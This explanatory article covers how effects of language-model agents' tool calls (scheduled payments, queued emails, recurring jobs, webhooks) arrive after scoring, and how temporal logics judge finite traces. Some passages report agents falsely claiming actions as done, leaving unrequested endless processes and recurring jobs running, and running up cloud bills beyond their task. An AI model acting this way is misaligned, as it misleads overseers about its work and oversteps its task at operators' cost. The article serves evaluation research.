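# Consequences of language-model agent actions that arrive after the run has been scored

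## Runs, traces and the moment of scoring

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by using software tools. The model reads an instruction, sends a request (a tool call) to a system such as a payment system, mail server or database, reads the reply and decides what to request next. It repeats this until it reports that the task is done or reaches a limit. Developers test agents by setting them tasks and scoring the results, and some also use the scores to train them.

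Evaluators commonly score the state they find when the agent stops, as Casheekar and Tangirala observe in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026). Many ordinary office actions have not taken effect by then. A transfer can wait in a bank's queue for three days, an email can go out the next morning, and a manager may read the agent's report on Wednesday and act on it. Evaluators who score the run on Monday may therefore pass an agent that has set a serious mistake in motion, or fail one that turns out to have done the job. The problem is to work out what such an early score can establish, and what evaluators, trainers and monitors can do about effects that come later.

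### The basic terms

A run is one bounded execution of an agent on a task, from the first instruction to the last action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, calls each attempt at a task a "trial". The boundary must be explicit because some agents work in short bursts over weeks. In one set-up of *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment for such agents, a fixed schedule starts the program, the model reasons and calls tools for a limited episode, and the program exits. The agent can also set one-time and recurring triggers, each with an optional note on its purpose. Each time the program starts, it begins a separate run, even if an earlier run set the trigger.

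The trace is the ordered record of a run's events, chiefly tool calls and their results. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each step as the tool's name, the arguments the model supplied, the result, and the step's position in the list. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) puts a tool's reply in the same entry as the call that prompted it, so each agent action takes up exactly one position.

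Scoring time is when a run receives its verdict, which may be a pass or fail or a number. It doesn't have to coincide with the last action. Casheekar and Tangirala distinguish the endpoint, when the evaluator stops requesting actions, from the state or observation period that determines the score. For example, an evaluator can stop an agent immediately but wait a week before judging it.

### A billing agent on a Monday afternoon

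Take an invented case. A company's billing agent works on Monday from 16:00 to 16:12, and an evaluator scores it at 16:15. The agent makes five calls:

- (a) It schedules a payment of 4,800 euros, to settle a supplier's invoice, for Thursday at 09:00.
- (b) It queues an email to a customer for Tuesday at 08:00.
- (c) It creates a job that sends payment reminders every night at 02:00, with no end date.
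- (d) It registers a webhook, a standing instruction to react to an event in another system. This one issues a refund whenever a customer files a dispute.
- (e) It sends a manager a report, on which she acts on Wednesday.

Each item has two parts. The call event is the recorded fact that the agent invoked a tool, for example "payment scheduled". The effect event is the resulting change in the world, for example "payment executed".

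| Time | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00 | The run begins | |
| Monday 16:05 | (a) Payment scheduled | Call |
| Monday 16:07 | (b) Email queued | Call |
| Monday 16:08 | (c) Nightly job created | Call |
| Monday 16:10 | (d) Webhook registered | Call |
| Monday 16:12 | (e) Report sent; the run ends | Call |
| **Monday 16:15** | **Scoring: five calls have succeeded, no effect has happened** | |
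| Tuesday 02:00, then every night | (c) Reminders go out | Effect |
| Tuesday 08:00 | (b) Email goes out | Effect |
| Wednesday | (e) The manager acts on the report | Effect |
| Thursday 09:00 | (a) Payment executed | Effect |
| No date, possibly never | (d) A customer files a dispute and a refund follows | Effect |

The payment system did change at 16:05, when it gained a new entry. *Cordon* (2026), a system that holds back an agent's side effects until it has validated them, treats a side effect as committed once it becomes durable or visible from outside. By that test, the entry committed on Monday, and the transfer of money will commit separately on Thursday. Either can correctly be called the effect event, depending on the requirement. If the company wants its supplier paid, the effect event is the transfer. Casheekar and Tangirala similarly treat "visible at the endpoint", "committed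 within 24 hours" and "eventually committed" as different outcomes for scoring, and an evaluator has to pick one in advance.

Checking the database instead of trusting the agent's closing message establishes the outcome only if it is settled when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", and the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The check works there because the reservation is either present or missing when the run ends. The same check on the billing agent at 16:15 finds an entry with the status "scheduled". A grader that looks for any payment entry will pass the run and one that looks for the status "paid" will fail it, but neither result shows whether the supplier will get the money.

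### How calls and effects come apart

The gap is easy to produce without a model. Casheekar and Tangirala replayed fixed tool calls in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, against a local service that acknowledged each write request and applied the write after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. They ran 200 trials under each of three scoring policies, with identical tool calls, and 150 of each 200 had a nonzero delay. Scoring at the endpoint gave 50 successes, all at zero delay. Scoring after each write had finished gave 200. Under the third policy, the evaluator cancelled any pending writes, confirmed the cancellation and then scored, which turned the 150 delayed writes into settled failures. The researchers chose the delays, so these counts don't estimate how often published benchmarks mislabel runs. Still, a delay of 25 milliseconds was enough to change the label, and the billing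 agent's payment has a delay of almost 65 hours.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, model an agent's workflow with separate entries for the attempt, the external effect, and what the runtime (the software that executes the agent's calls) observed, which can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". In one of their examples, a runtime pays an invoice but receives no acknowledgement, so it tries again and pays twice.

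In the double payment, the effect has happened but the runtime has no confirmation of it. The billing agent's case is the opposite, because on Monday at 16:05 the runtime has a valid acknowledgement for a payment that may never happen. Trofimov and Novikov reserve "unknown" for an outcome that is already determined. Thursday's transfer has no outcome yet at 16:15 on Monday, so a better log or a status query that day could at most confirm that the payment is still in the queue.

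Some calls have no effect. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a trace in which an agent working for a caller named alice asked to resolve a support ticket but gave "audit" as the resolver. The simulated system refused, and its stored state did not change. A second request, in alice's name, succeeded. Anyone who counted requests as effects would have wrongly recorded the first as a forbidden change.

All this limits what automatic checking can do with a trace. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, checks the executions of a running system against a formal requirement. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) names two sources of uncertainty: the observer typically sees only some of the system's events, and only a finite beginning of an execution that may go on. Both apply to the billing agent. A week in which the transfer clears on Thursday and a week in which the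 account turns out to be empty can start with the same Monday trace. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in recorded runs including about 36,700 from AgentDojo, the value of formal checking depended as much on what the trace records as on what the specification language can express. A rule about "payment executed", for example, matches nothing in a trace that contains only "payment scheduled".

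### Pending effects and pending obligations

A pending effect is an effect event that the run set in motion but that has not yet happened at scoring time. It will happen unless something stops it, and it may be harmful. The 4,800 euros may be on their way to the wrong account, or the nightly job may pester customers who have already paid. The effects in (d) and (e) are less certain to happen, because the refund waits for an event the agent does not control, and the report has consequences only through the manager's decision.

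A pending effect can also be stopped only for a limited time. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer before the agent's side withdraws it. The withdrawal succeeds but doesn't undo what the supplier has already done. Similarly, if the company retracts the agent's report on Thursday, it can't undo what the manager did in response on Wednesday.

A pending obligation is something that must still happen, or that someone must still do, for a requirement to be met. The danger is that it never happens. Suppose the company requires its supplier's invoice to be paid. At 16:15 that obligation is open, and the queued transfer is the pending effect that should discharge it. If the account is short of funds on Thursday, the transfer fails and the obligation remains. If a supervisor cancels the transfer on Tuesday, there is no longer a risk of a wrong payment, but the supplier is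 still waiting for the money. An effect can also be pending without an obligation, as with the webhook, which may issue refunds for years although none of the company's requirements called for it.

An obligation can also remain unmet when no further effect is pending. *Do Not Restart* (2026), which covers one model taking over a task from another, gives the example of an invoice that the first model has confirmed and paid, but whose receipt has not been delivered. The second model has to leave the payment alone, deliver the receipt and verify that it arrived. If it checks only the payment, it will stop too early, and if it restarts the task, it may pay twice.

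Agents create obligations of this kind by talking. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study chatbots that say "I will remind you tomorrow" but cannot do it. They define a commitment by who owes what to whom, what triggers it, the time window for the action, and what would release the debtor. A promise is empty if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime could carry it out. Where a suitable tool exists, they call the promise "anchored" only if the agent calls that tool in the same turn.

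Tang and colleagues put 293 follow-up requests to the models. With no tools and no information about what persists after the conversation, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters made an empty promise or falsely reported the action as done in 45.9% of responses. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%. When given tools that could have backed a promise, every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, still made some promises without making the tool call. The test for anchoring is also lenient, because it checks only that a call to a suitable tool is present, not that its arguments match the promise. An agent that promises a reminder for Tuesday and schedules it for Wednesday therefore counts as anchored.

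### Always, eventually, next and until

"The invoice must be paid" is a requirement about the order of events. The standard notation for such requirements is temporal logic, which adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls it the dominant specification language for verifying language-model agents.

| Operator | Symbols | A reading from the billing example |
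|---|---|---|
| Always | □ or G | At every point, no single payment exceeds 5,000 euros. |
| Eventually | ◇ or F | At some point, the 4,800 euros leave the account. |
| Next | ○ or X | Directly after scheduling the payment, the agent queues the customer email. |
| Until | U | The nightly job stays active until somebody deletes it, and somebody does delete it. |

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) takes "next" and "until" as basic and derives "eventually" and "always" from them. "Eventually *p*" is defined as "true until *p*". Since "true" holds at every moment, this requires only that *p* occur. "Always *p*" is defined as "not eventually not *p*". The derivation also explains the second half of the table's reading of "until", which requires that the event after "until" occur. If the reminder job runs forever and nobody deletes it, the formula is false.

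"Next" refers to position in the trace. For Xiao and colleagues, it means the agent's next action, whether that comes a second or an hour later. The survey's example of the operator is a rule that a check of the output must directly follow every tool call. The billing agent breaks this rule at 16:05, because its next action is to queue an email.

Together, the operators can express the rule Alamdari and colleagues use, that a valid invoice, once received, must eventually be paid. In symbols, this is □(invoice → ◇paid). Payment on the same day or months later satisfies the rule, since "eventually" sets no deadline. Xiao and colleagues say that the trigger in such a rule, here the invoice, creates an obligation, and a later response discharges it.

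Whether the billing agent has met its obligation depends on which event the rule uses for "paid". The agent has met it by 16:05 if the rule uses the call event "payment scheduled", but the obligation is still open when the run ends if the rule uses the effect event "payment executed". Elkoussy and Perez avoid this difficulty in their own example, in which a "cite" call must eventually follow every search, because the agent makes both calls itself and both can appear in its trace. Thursday's transfer is not a call by the agent. A further difficulty is that Alamdari and colleagues define the truth of such formulas over infinite sequences of states, whereas the billing agent's trace stops at 16:12 on Monday, with no payment in it and nothing that rules out a later one.

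## How an action takes effect after the run ends

The billing agent's program exits at 16:12 on Monday but can still cause a payment on Thursday, because its call left an instruction in another system. That system stores the instruction, waits for a trigger and carries it out. How it does so determines whether the effect comes on time, late or not at all, how long someone can withdraw the instruction, and who is told if it fails.

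### Scheduled and recurring jobs

A scheduler is a program that stores tasks and starts each one at a set time. Many use the notation of the Unix tool cron, in which `0 2 * * *` means every night at 02:00.

Hermes, an agent program from the company Nous Research, has an unusually well-documented scheduler. The company's *Cron Internals* explains the mechanism, and its *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* is the user guide. To create a job, the agent calls the `cronjob_manage` tool with a schedule and a prompt, the text that a model will receive when the job fires. The scheduler saves both in a file on disk, so the job survives a restart. The saved record also contains the next firing time and the number of repeats, which is left blank if the job repeats indefinitely.

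Every 60 seconds, a background process called the gateway checks for due jobs. For each one, it opens a new agent session with no memory of the earlier conversation, gives it the prompt and sends the answer to a chosen destination. Each firing is therefore a new run, and it may use a different model, because Hermes uses the current default unless someone has tied the job to a particular model. If the company changes its default on Wednesday, Thursday's job will run on a model the evaluator never scored.

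Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, which documents a toolkit for building agents, describes a more rigid arrangement. The agent's code stores a time, the name of a function and the data to pass to it. The platform wakes the agent at that time and runs the function. Because the record holds the function's name and not its code, if a developer edits the function before the scheduled time, the edited version runs.

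The trace contains the call and its reply, which in Cloudflare's case includes the job's ID, type, data and next firing time. It doesn't contain the firing, which Hermes, for example, records in a separate database. Counting calls in the trace can also give the wrong number of jobs. In Cloudflare's toolkit, repeating an identical request for an interval job returns the existing job, while a request with different data creates a second one. An agent that corrects a typo in a reminder and schedules it again will have both versions running unless it cancels the first.

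A job can be cancelled until it starts. Cloudflare's cancel function returns "false" if it can't find the job, which may mean the job has already run. Hermes can also interrupt a job in progress, but that doesn't undo what the job has already done. Pausing is weaker than cancelling, because a recurring Hermes job that comes due during a pause normally runs once soon after it is resumed. An evaluator who pauses all jobs to inspect them may therefore trigger one by resuming them.

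If a job fails, the scheduler notifies people. Hermes sends a notice to a chat and, by default, withholds repeat notices of the same error for six hours. Solace's *Scheduling Tasks (Experimental)* describes a scheduler that notifies the task's owner when a task completes, fails or times out, and pauses the task after ten consecutive failures. The run that created the job has ended by then, so the agent learns of the failure only if someone tells a later run about it.

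### Late, once or never

If the scheduler is down when a job is due, it has to decide afterwards whether to run the job late. Hermes allows a grace period of half the interval between firings, with a minimum of two minutes and a maximum of two hours. For the billing agent's nightly reminders, half the interval is 12 hours, so the two-hour maximum applies. If the machine comes back at 03:30, the reminders go out 90 minutes late.

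Suppose instead that the machine is off from Monday evening until 10:00 on Friday, and the job misses four nights. According to *Cron Internals*, Hermes by default fires the job once on Friday to catch up, but the operator can set it to skip missed firings. According to the user guide, however, late firings happen only within the grace period. On either account, customers receive at most one reminder instead of the four expected from the trace.

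One-off jobs have a shorter grace period. Hermes normally drops a one-off job that is more than 120 seconds late and logs the reason. Solace's scheduler still runs one if it is less than ten minutes late. When Anthropic introduced scheduled tasks in its desktop agent Cowork in early 2026, Cowork skipped any task that came due while the computer was asleep or the app was closed, according to a notice that the software developer Simon Willison quoted.

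If the billing agent had scheduled its payment through one of these systems and the machine had been down from 08:55 to 09:05 on Thursday, Solace's scheduler would have started the payment job five minutes late. Hermes would have dropped the job, and the supplier would not have been paid. A skipped payment could go unnoticed for a while, because Solace lists no notification for skipped tasks, only an entry in the task's history and a warning in the log.

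Schedulers can be less reliable than their documentation suggests. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed agents for two weeks in a live laboratory environment. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and their scheduled tasks frequently failed to start. Often a person had to notice the failure and restart the job or trigger it by hand. An upgrade during the study fixed some of the faults.

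Crashes carry the opposite danger, that a job fires twice. Hermes deals with this in four steps for recurring jobs:

1. Before starting a due job, the scheduler moves the job's next firing time forward. Otherwise, a job that crashed the machine would start again after every restart.
2. In the same write to disk, it records a "pending slot" with the original time and the process responsible. Without this note, a crash just after step 1 would make the firing disappear.
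3. The process claims the job and clears the slot. From this point on, the job may have effects in the world.
4. If a later scan finds a pending slot whose process has died, the scheduler restores the original time once. The usual rules about lateness then apply.

A crash before the claim is harmless, because the job hasn't done anything yet. If the crash comes after the claim, the scheduler can't determine whether the reminders went out. Hermes marks such an attempt "unknown" and doesn't retry it, leaving it for a person to review. This protects customers from receiving the reminder twice, but some may never receive it. Nous Research states that the execution records don't guarantee that each effect happens exactly once, because there is no proof that an interrupted attempt finished.

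### Queued messages

A message queue is a stored list of outgoing messages that a separate program works through. When a Hermes job has something to send, it writes the text to a queue on disk and sets its own status to "delivery_queued". A background process later takes each message at most once and marks it "delivered", "failed" or "suppressed". If that process dies while sending, Hermes doesn't retry, because the message may already have arrived.

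An evaluator can easily misread the resulting status. Hermes records the interrupted message as a failed delivery, even though the recipient may have it. A job whose message is suppressed still gets the status "ok", so Nous Research tells developers never to treat "ok" as proof that the user received the result. Hermes can also send a job's output to another agent on the same machine, and "ok" then means only that the other agent's system has accepted the message. The second agent may act on it later, in a run of its own.

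The billing agent's email, scheduled for Tuesday at 08:00, waits in the mail provider's queue in the same way. The company can withdraw it until the provider starts to send it. If the recipient's server doesn't respond, delivery may take days, because RFC 5321, the internet standard for mail transfer, recommends that the sending server keep trying for at least four to five days. If the sending server gives up, it sends a failure notice to the sender's address, which helps only if a person or a later run reads that mailbox.

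### Webhooks and other standing rules

The billing agent sets up its webhook by registering a web address with the payment provider to be notified of disputes. The provider stores the registration and sends a request to that address when a customer files a dispute. A program on the company's side then issues the refund. The company can prevent refunds by deleting the registration or changing the program.

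The trace shows that the registration succeeded, but it contains no date for the first dispute. The company can cancel at any time before a dispute arrives, but it gets no warning, so the deadline is hard to use. Mail-forwarding rules and automatic account top-ups work similarly, since each waits for a condition and then acts without further approval.

The response to the event may involve a model. Hermes can attach a stored job to a webhook, so that an alert from another service immediately opens a new agent session. The wording of the alert and the model in use at the time then both influence what happens.

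If the receiving program is down, the provider may retry later, depending on its own rules. The hosted version of Hermes uses such retries deliberately. An outside scheduler triggers each job through a webhook. If an operator has paused Hermes, the webhook returns an error code with an instruction to retry after 60 seconds, so the job runs after the pause instead of being lost.

### Deferred payments

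A bank transfer has up to three stages. In execution, the payer's bank debits the payer's account. In settlement, the two banks transfer the money between themselves. Sometimes there is also a return, in which the recipient's bank sends the money back.

For euro transfers within the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive sets the main deadlines. A payer can revoke a future-dated order until the end of the business day before the agreed date. If the billing agent has already placed its order with the bank, the company can stop the payment only until close of business on Wednesday. If the order is still in the company's own scheduler, the company can cancel it until the scheduler sends it to the bank on Thursday morning.

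An ordinary transfer must reach the supplier's bank by the end of the next business day, in this case Friday. An instant transfer takes at most ten seconds. If the account is short of funds, the company's bank can refuse the order. The bank must then notify the company, but nobody has to notify the agent.

The money can still go back to the company after it reaches the supplier's bank. Under the SEPA credit transfer scheme, the common rulebook for such payments, the supplier's bank has three banking days after settlement to return money that it can't credit, for example because the account is closed. A payment that settles on Friday may therefore come back as late as the following Wednesday. If the bank has already credited the supplier, the company can only ask for the money back. For a payment sent twice by mistake, the company's bank has ten banking days to make the request, and the supplier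 may have to agree.

Direct debits, in which the recipient collects the money, stay reversible for longer. A payer has eight weeks to demand a refund of an authorised debit and up to 13 months for an unauthorised one. An agent that collects customers' fees this way may record every collection as successful, but customers may reverse some of them two months later.

### Servers, credentials and files left behind

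Some actions continue to have effects after the run without further instruction. An agent may start a server, launch a background process or create an access key for its task and never remove it. The trace shows the creation, but an evaluator has to notice that no removal follows. Someone with the right permissions can usually delete what the agent left behind at any time, but only if they know it exists.

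Shapira and colleagues describe such a case first-hand. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and to monitor whether the file became outdated. Ash started two background scripts that looped endlessly and reported that the setup was complete. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly predicted that they would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

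In another test, the researchers told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge. Flux also created a recurring job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash. Neither request asked for a permanent process. The researchers were trying to provoke loops, so these cases don't show how common leftover processes are in ordinary use.

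An agent can run up a large bill for cloud servers before its operator notices. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent that had full access to its operator's Amazon cloud account and instructions to scan DN42, a hobbyist network. The agent chose five large servers and then repeatedly reapplied its set-up template, which duplicated everything. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. The DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work.

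The agent in that case appears to have still been working, so the money was spent on unsupervised activity rather than on something left over from a finished run. The billing delay matters in both situations. A request to start a server appears in Amazon's logs within minutes, but the cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in the billing data. An evaluator who checks spending at the end of a short run may therefore find almost nothing, even if the servers are still running.

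Attackers can use a stolen access key without any action by the agent. InfoQ also reports that attackers extracted keys from a three-person agency's server and ran up a $14,000 bill for AI models in one day, when the agency normally paid $10 to $15 a month. People had set up those keys, but a key that an agent creates and forgets carries the same risk.

Files are usually harmless in themselves, but later runs may read them. Hermes starts each scheduled job without the earlier conversation but loads the agent's saved memory file. If the agent saves a wrong supplier name there on Monday, the error can affect Thursday's job.

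There is little public documentation of what finished runs leave behind, and most reported cases involve agents or recurring checks that were still active while nobody was watching. Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* cites a user whose copy of OpenClaw checked for tasks every 30 minutes. Each check sent about 120,000 tokens to an expensive model, and about 25 checks overnight cost $18.75. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, the head of the software company Maxio, caused a loss of about $1,000 over one weekend.

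### Dated, event-triggered and open-ended effects

For scoring, what matters most about a pending effect is when an evaluator could know how it turned out. Three kinds differ in this respect:

- **Dated effects** have a last date, after which the effect has either happened or failed. The billing agent's payment and its queued email are dated. The last date has to include any permitted lateness, so for the payment it is Friday if the requirement is that the money arrives, and the following Wednesday if the evaluator also wants to rule out a return.
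- **Event-triggered effects** wait for an external event that may never happen, as the refund and the consequences of the agent's report do.
- **Open-ended effects** have no last date. Each of the nightly reminders has a time, but the series has no end.

An effect can be both event-triggered and open-ended. The refund webhook is both, because it can respond to any number of disputes for as long as it exists. If the agent had registered it for 30 days, it would be event-triggered only, and an evaluator could finish assessing it after those 30 days.

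| Route | Kind | Last chance to cancel | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off scheduled job | Dated | When the job starts | Until the set time, plus at most 2 minutes (Hermes) or 10 minutes (Solace) after an outage |
| Queued email | Dated | When the provider starts to send it | Until the set time, plus up to several days of retries |
| Future-dated euro transfer | Dated | End of the business day before | Until the set date, plus one business day to arrive and three banking days for a return |
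| Recurring job | Open-ended | Before each firing; removal stops all later ones | At most one interval to the first effect |
| Webhook or other standing rule | Event-triggered, usually open-ended | Before the event, which comes without warning | Unknown |
| Running server or background process | Open-ended | At any time, but past costs remain | None for the activity, up to a day for the bill |
| Live access key | Event-triggered, open-ended unless the key expires | Before someone misuses it | Unknown |

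The type that a scheduler records for a job doesn't always show which kind of effect the job will have. Cloudflare describes a pattern in which a function runs once after a delay and, as its last step, schedules its own next execution. The database holds only one job at a time, with the type "delayed" and a single date. A grader that relies on this type will classify the effect as dated, although it will continue until somebody stops it. Hermes's hosted version looks similar because its outside scheduler holds only the next firing of each recurring job. An evaluator has to read the function's code or the agent's own job record to recognise such effects as open-ended.

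## What a verdict on a finite trace says about later events

The billing agent's trace stops at 16:12 on Monday, but temporal logic formulas describe sequences of events that may never end. An evaluator who wants a verdict at 16:15 has to decide how to treat whatever happens after 16:12. Researchers in runtime verification have developed three main ways to do this, which can give different verdicts on the same trace. All three use linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard logic of "always", "eventually", "next" and "until".

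### Treating the last event as the end

LTLf, or LTL on finite traces, evaluates a formula as if nothing happens after the last event. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) defines the operators with their usual meanings but applies them only to positions in the trace. "Eventually *p*" requires *p* to hold by the last position, and "always *p*" requires *p* to hold only through the last position. "*p* until *q*" requires *q* to occur within the trace, and "next *p*" requires a next position at which *p* holds.

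At the last position of a trace, "the next call is a log entry" and "the next call is not a log entry" are both false, because there is no next call. Logicians therefore add a "weak next", which is always true at the last position. AgentLTL, the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez, has only the strong "next", which is always false there. A rule requiring a log call directly after every payment call will therefore fail any run whose last call is a payment.

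LTLf suits processes that end. De Giacomo and colleagues use it for business processes, in which each case should reach one of several planned end states. An agent's run ends only in the sense that the agent makes no more calls. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) reject finite-trace logics for monitoring because they hold that the system's behaviour goes on after the observation ends.

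### Checking every possible continuation

LTL3 has three verdicts. Let *u* be the finite record, φ the formula, and *w* any infinite sequence of later events. The verdict is:

- **true** if *u* followed by *w* satisfies φ for every *w*;
- **false** if *u* followed by *w* violates φ for every *w*;
- **unknown** in all other cases.

The continuations include those in which nothing of interest ever happens again, so the definition still works if the company closes on Tuesday.

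Amjad and colleagues call a finite record "definitive" for a property if every infinite continuation of it has that property. Any record that contains a scheduling call, for example, is definitive for "eventually the agent schedules a payment". Every extension of a definitive record is also definitive, so the evaluator can stop watching once the record is definitive.

Amjad and colleagues also prove that the infinite sequences satisfying a formula determine which finite records settle it. LTL3 is therefore ordinary LTL presented differently, and "unknown" means that no truth value is available yet. An evaluator who awards half a point for "unknown", as if it were halfway between true and false, is adding their own judgement. The researchers checked all their proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument.

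Evaluators can't always work out the LTL3 verdict on a compound rule from the verdicts on its parts. On Monday, "the bank eventually executes the payment" and "the bank never executes the payment" are both unknown, but the rule that joins them with "or" is true. "The bank eventually executes the payment, or a customer eventually files a dispute" also joins two unknown parts, but the whole rule is unknown. A grader that checks parts separately and then combines the results can therefore miss a final verdict.

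### Adding provisional verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) point out in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that LTL3 leaves many practical rules at "unknown" forever. They propose a four-valued logic, RV-LTL, that has to meet several conditions, two of which concern the future. Impartiality forbids a verdict of true or false while some continuation would lead to the other result. Anticipation requires a verdict of true or false as soon as every continuation leads to that result.

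A logic with only two truth values can't be impartial, because it has to assign one of them even when the outcome is still open. A grader that can only pass or fail a run has the same limitation, so its verdict will be premature for some rules and some records.

RV-LTL adopts the LTL3 verdict when that is true or false. When it is unknown, RV-LTL uses the finite-trace verdict and marks it as presumptive. In the terms that later authors use, the four values are:

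- **Permanently satisfied:** the rule holds, and no continuation can break it.
- **Currently satisfied:** the rule holds if the record stops here, but some continuation would break it.
- **Currently violated:** the rule fails if the record stops here, but some continuation would satisfy it.
- **Permanently violated:** the rule fails, and no continuation can repair it.

The permanent values are final verdicts, and the current values are provisional.

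A permanent violation can arise before any forbidden event. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number that must rise at every step and equal 2 at some point. If it goes from 0 to 3, it has risen as required but can never return to 2. Similarly, suppose the company requires the bank to execute a particular order and forbids it to execute any order after a cancellation. If a supervisor cancels the order on Tuesday, the combined requirement is permanently violated two days before the payment was due.

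### Three rules at 16:15 on Monday

Suppose the evaluator's record includes every bank execution and outgoing email. At 16:15, it contains the five calls but no executions or emails.

| Rule | Formula | LTLf | LTL3 | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually the agent schedules a payment | ◇scheduled | True | True | Permanently satisfied |
| The bank eventually executes every scheduled payment | □(scheduled → ◇executed) | False | Unknown | Currently violated |
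| No email ever goes to a wrong address | □¬misaddressed | True | Unknown | Currently satisfied |

The agent scheduled a payment at 16:05, and nothing that happens later can change that, so all three logics agree on the scheduling rule.

The record contains "scheduled" with no later "executed". LTLf treats the record as complete, so the execution rule is false. Under LTL3 the rule is unknown, because the bank may or may not execute the payment on Thursday.

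The rule about emails holds so far because the customer's email is still in the queue. LTLf again treats the trace as complete, but one misaddressed email tomorrow would break the rule.

A prohibition such as the email rule can never be "currently violated", because a single breach is permanent. Likewise, a plain "eventually" rule can never be "currently satisfied", because it is permanently satisfied once the required event happens. When the LTL3 verdict for one of these simple rules is "unknown", an evaluator can therefore tell which provisional value applies. RV-LTL is more informative for mixed rules such as the payments rule, which can be in either provisional state.

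### False passes and false fails

Let *u* be Monday's record and *v* the events that actually follow. If *u* satisfies a rule but *u* followed by *v* violates it, passing the run on Monday is a false pass. If *u* violates the rule but *u* followed by *v* satisfies it, failing the run on Monday is a false fail. By definition, only a currently satisfied rule can lead to a false pass, and only a currently violated rule can lead to a false fail. Permanent verdicts stay correct if the trace is accurate.

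Both errors can happen in the same week. Suppose the queued email goes to an outdated address on Tuesday, the bank executes the payment on Thursday, and the agent schedules another payment the following Monday.

| After this event | Execution rule | Email rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:15, scoring | Currently violated | Currently satisfied |
| Tuesday 08:00, email goes to the wrong address | Currently violated | Permanently violated |
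| Thursday 09:00, bank executes the payment | Currently satisfied | Permanently violated |
| Next Monday, agent schedules another payment | Currently violated | Permanently violated |

An evaluator who used LTLf on Monday would have failed the agent on the payment and passed it on the email, and by Thursday both verdicts would have turned out wrong.

The evaluator can sometimes prevent the false pass on the email by checking the call instead of the effect. The run would already have broken the rule "the agent never queues an email to an address that isn't in the customer's file" at 16:07 on Monday. This works only if the trace includes the address and the address was already wrong then. If the customer changed addresses on Monday evening, the call was correct and only its effect was wrong.

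Because of the false fail on the payment, an idle agent scores better on the execution rule on Monday than one that has correctly arranged to pay the supplier. The idle agent schedules no payments, so the bank has nothing to execute and the agent passes the rule under LTLf. The evaluator can add the scheduling rule to catch idle agents, but then no agent that schedules a payment for Thursday can satisfy both rules on Monday.

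No choice of logic can prevent a false pass when the formula mentions only a call event. If the account is empty on Thursday, the scheduling rule remains permanently satisfied even though the supplier has not been paid. This error is easy to overlook because the verdict is labelled final.

### Why an unbounded response rule stays open

The execution rule has the general form "every request eventually gets an answer", or □(request → ◇answer). No finite record can settle a rule of this form if requests and answers can occur in any order. Bauer and colleagues and Amjad and colleagues both give the short proof:

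1. Take any finite record *u*.
2. Continue *u* with an answer at every later step. Every request then has an answer after it, so the rule holds.
3. Continue *u* instead with a request at every later step and no answers. These requests never get an answer, so the rule fails.
4. The same *u* therefore allows both outcomes and doesn't settle the rule. Since *u* could be any finite record, no finite record does.

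The proof doesn't depend on the length of the record. Under LTL3, the rule is still undecided after ten years of punctual payments, just as it is after Monday's trace, because the next payment might never go through.

Knowledge about the world can rule out some continuations. If the company has dissolved, closed its accounts and paid its last bill, nobody can schedule another payment, so the continuation in step 3 is impossible. The evaluator can then treat the rule as settled, but this relies on facts that are not in the formula.

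A more practical solution is to change the rule, either by limiting it to one payment or by adding a deadline. The two changes have different effects:

| Rule | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank eventually executes this payment | Yes | No |
| The bank executes this payment by Friday | Yes | Yes |
| The bank eventually executes every scheduled payment | No | No |
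| The bank executes every scheduled payment within four days | No | Yes |
| No email ever goes to a wrong address | No | Yes |

Limiting the rule to one payment makes success provable but not failure. If the bank refuses the transfer on Thursday, someone may still make the payment next month, which would satisfy "eventually". A deadline makes failure provable, as long as the record shows that the deadline has passed. With both changes, the evaluator will have a final verdict by the end of Friday.

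Amjad and colleagues describe the same distinctions in general terms. A finite record can demonstrate any violation of a safety property and any satisfaction of a guarantee property. They prove that a final verdict is certain to arrive only for properties that are both safety and guarantee properties. In the table, only the rule about one payment by Friday is both.

### Monitorable in a weaker sense

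Winkler and colleagues state that every LTLf formula is monitorable, although not every LTL property is. They use "monitorable" in a weaker sense, meaning that a monitor can determine after every event which of the four values applies, even if that value remains provisional forever. Their claim is therefore consistent with the proof about response rules.

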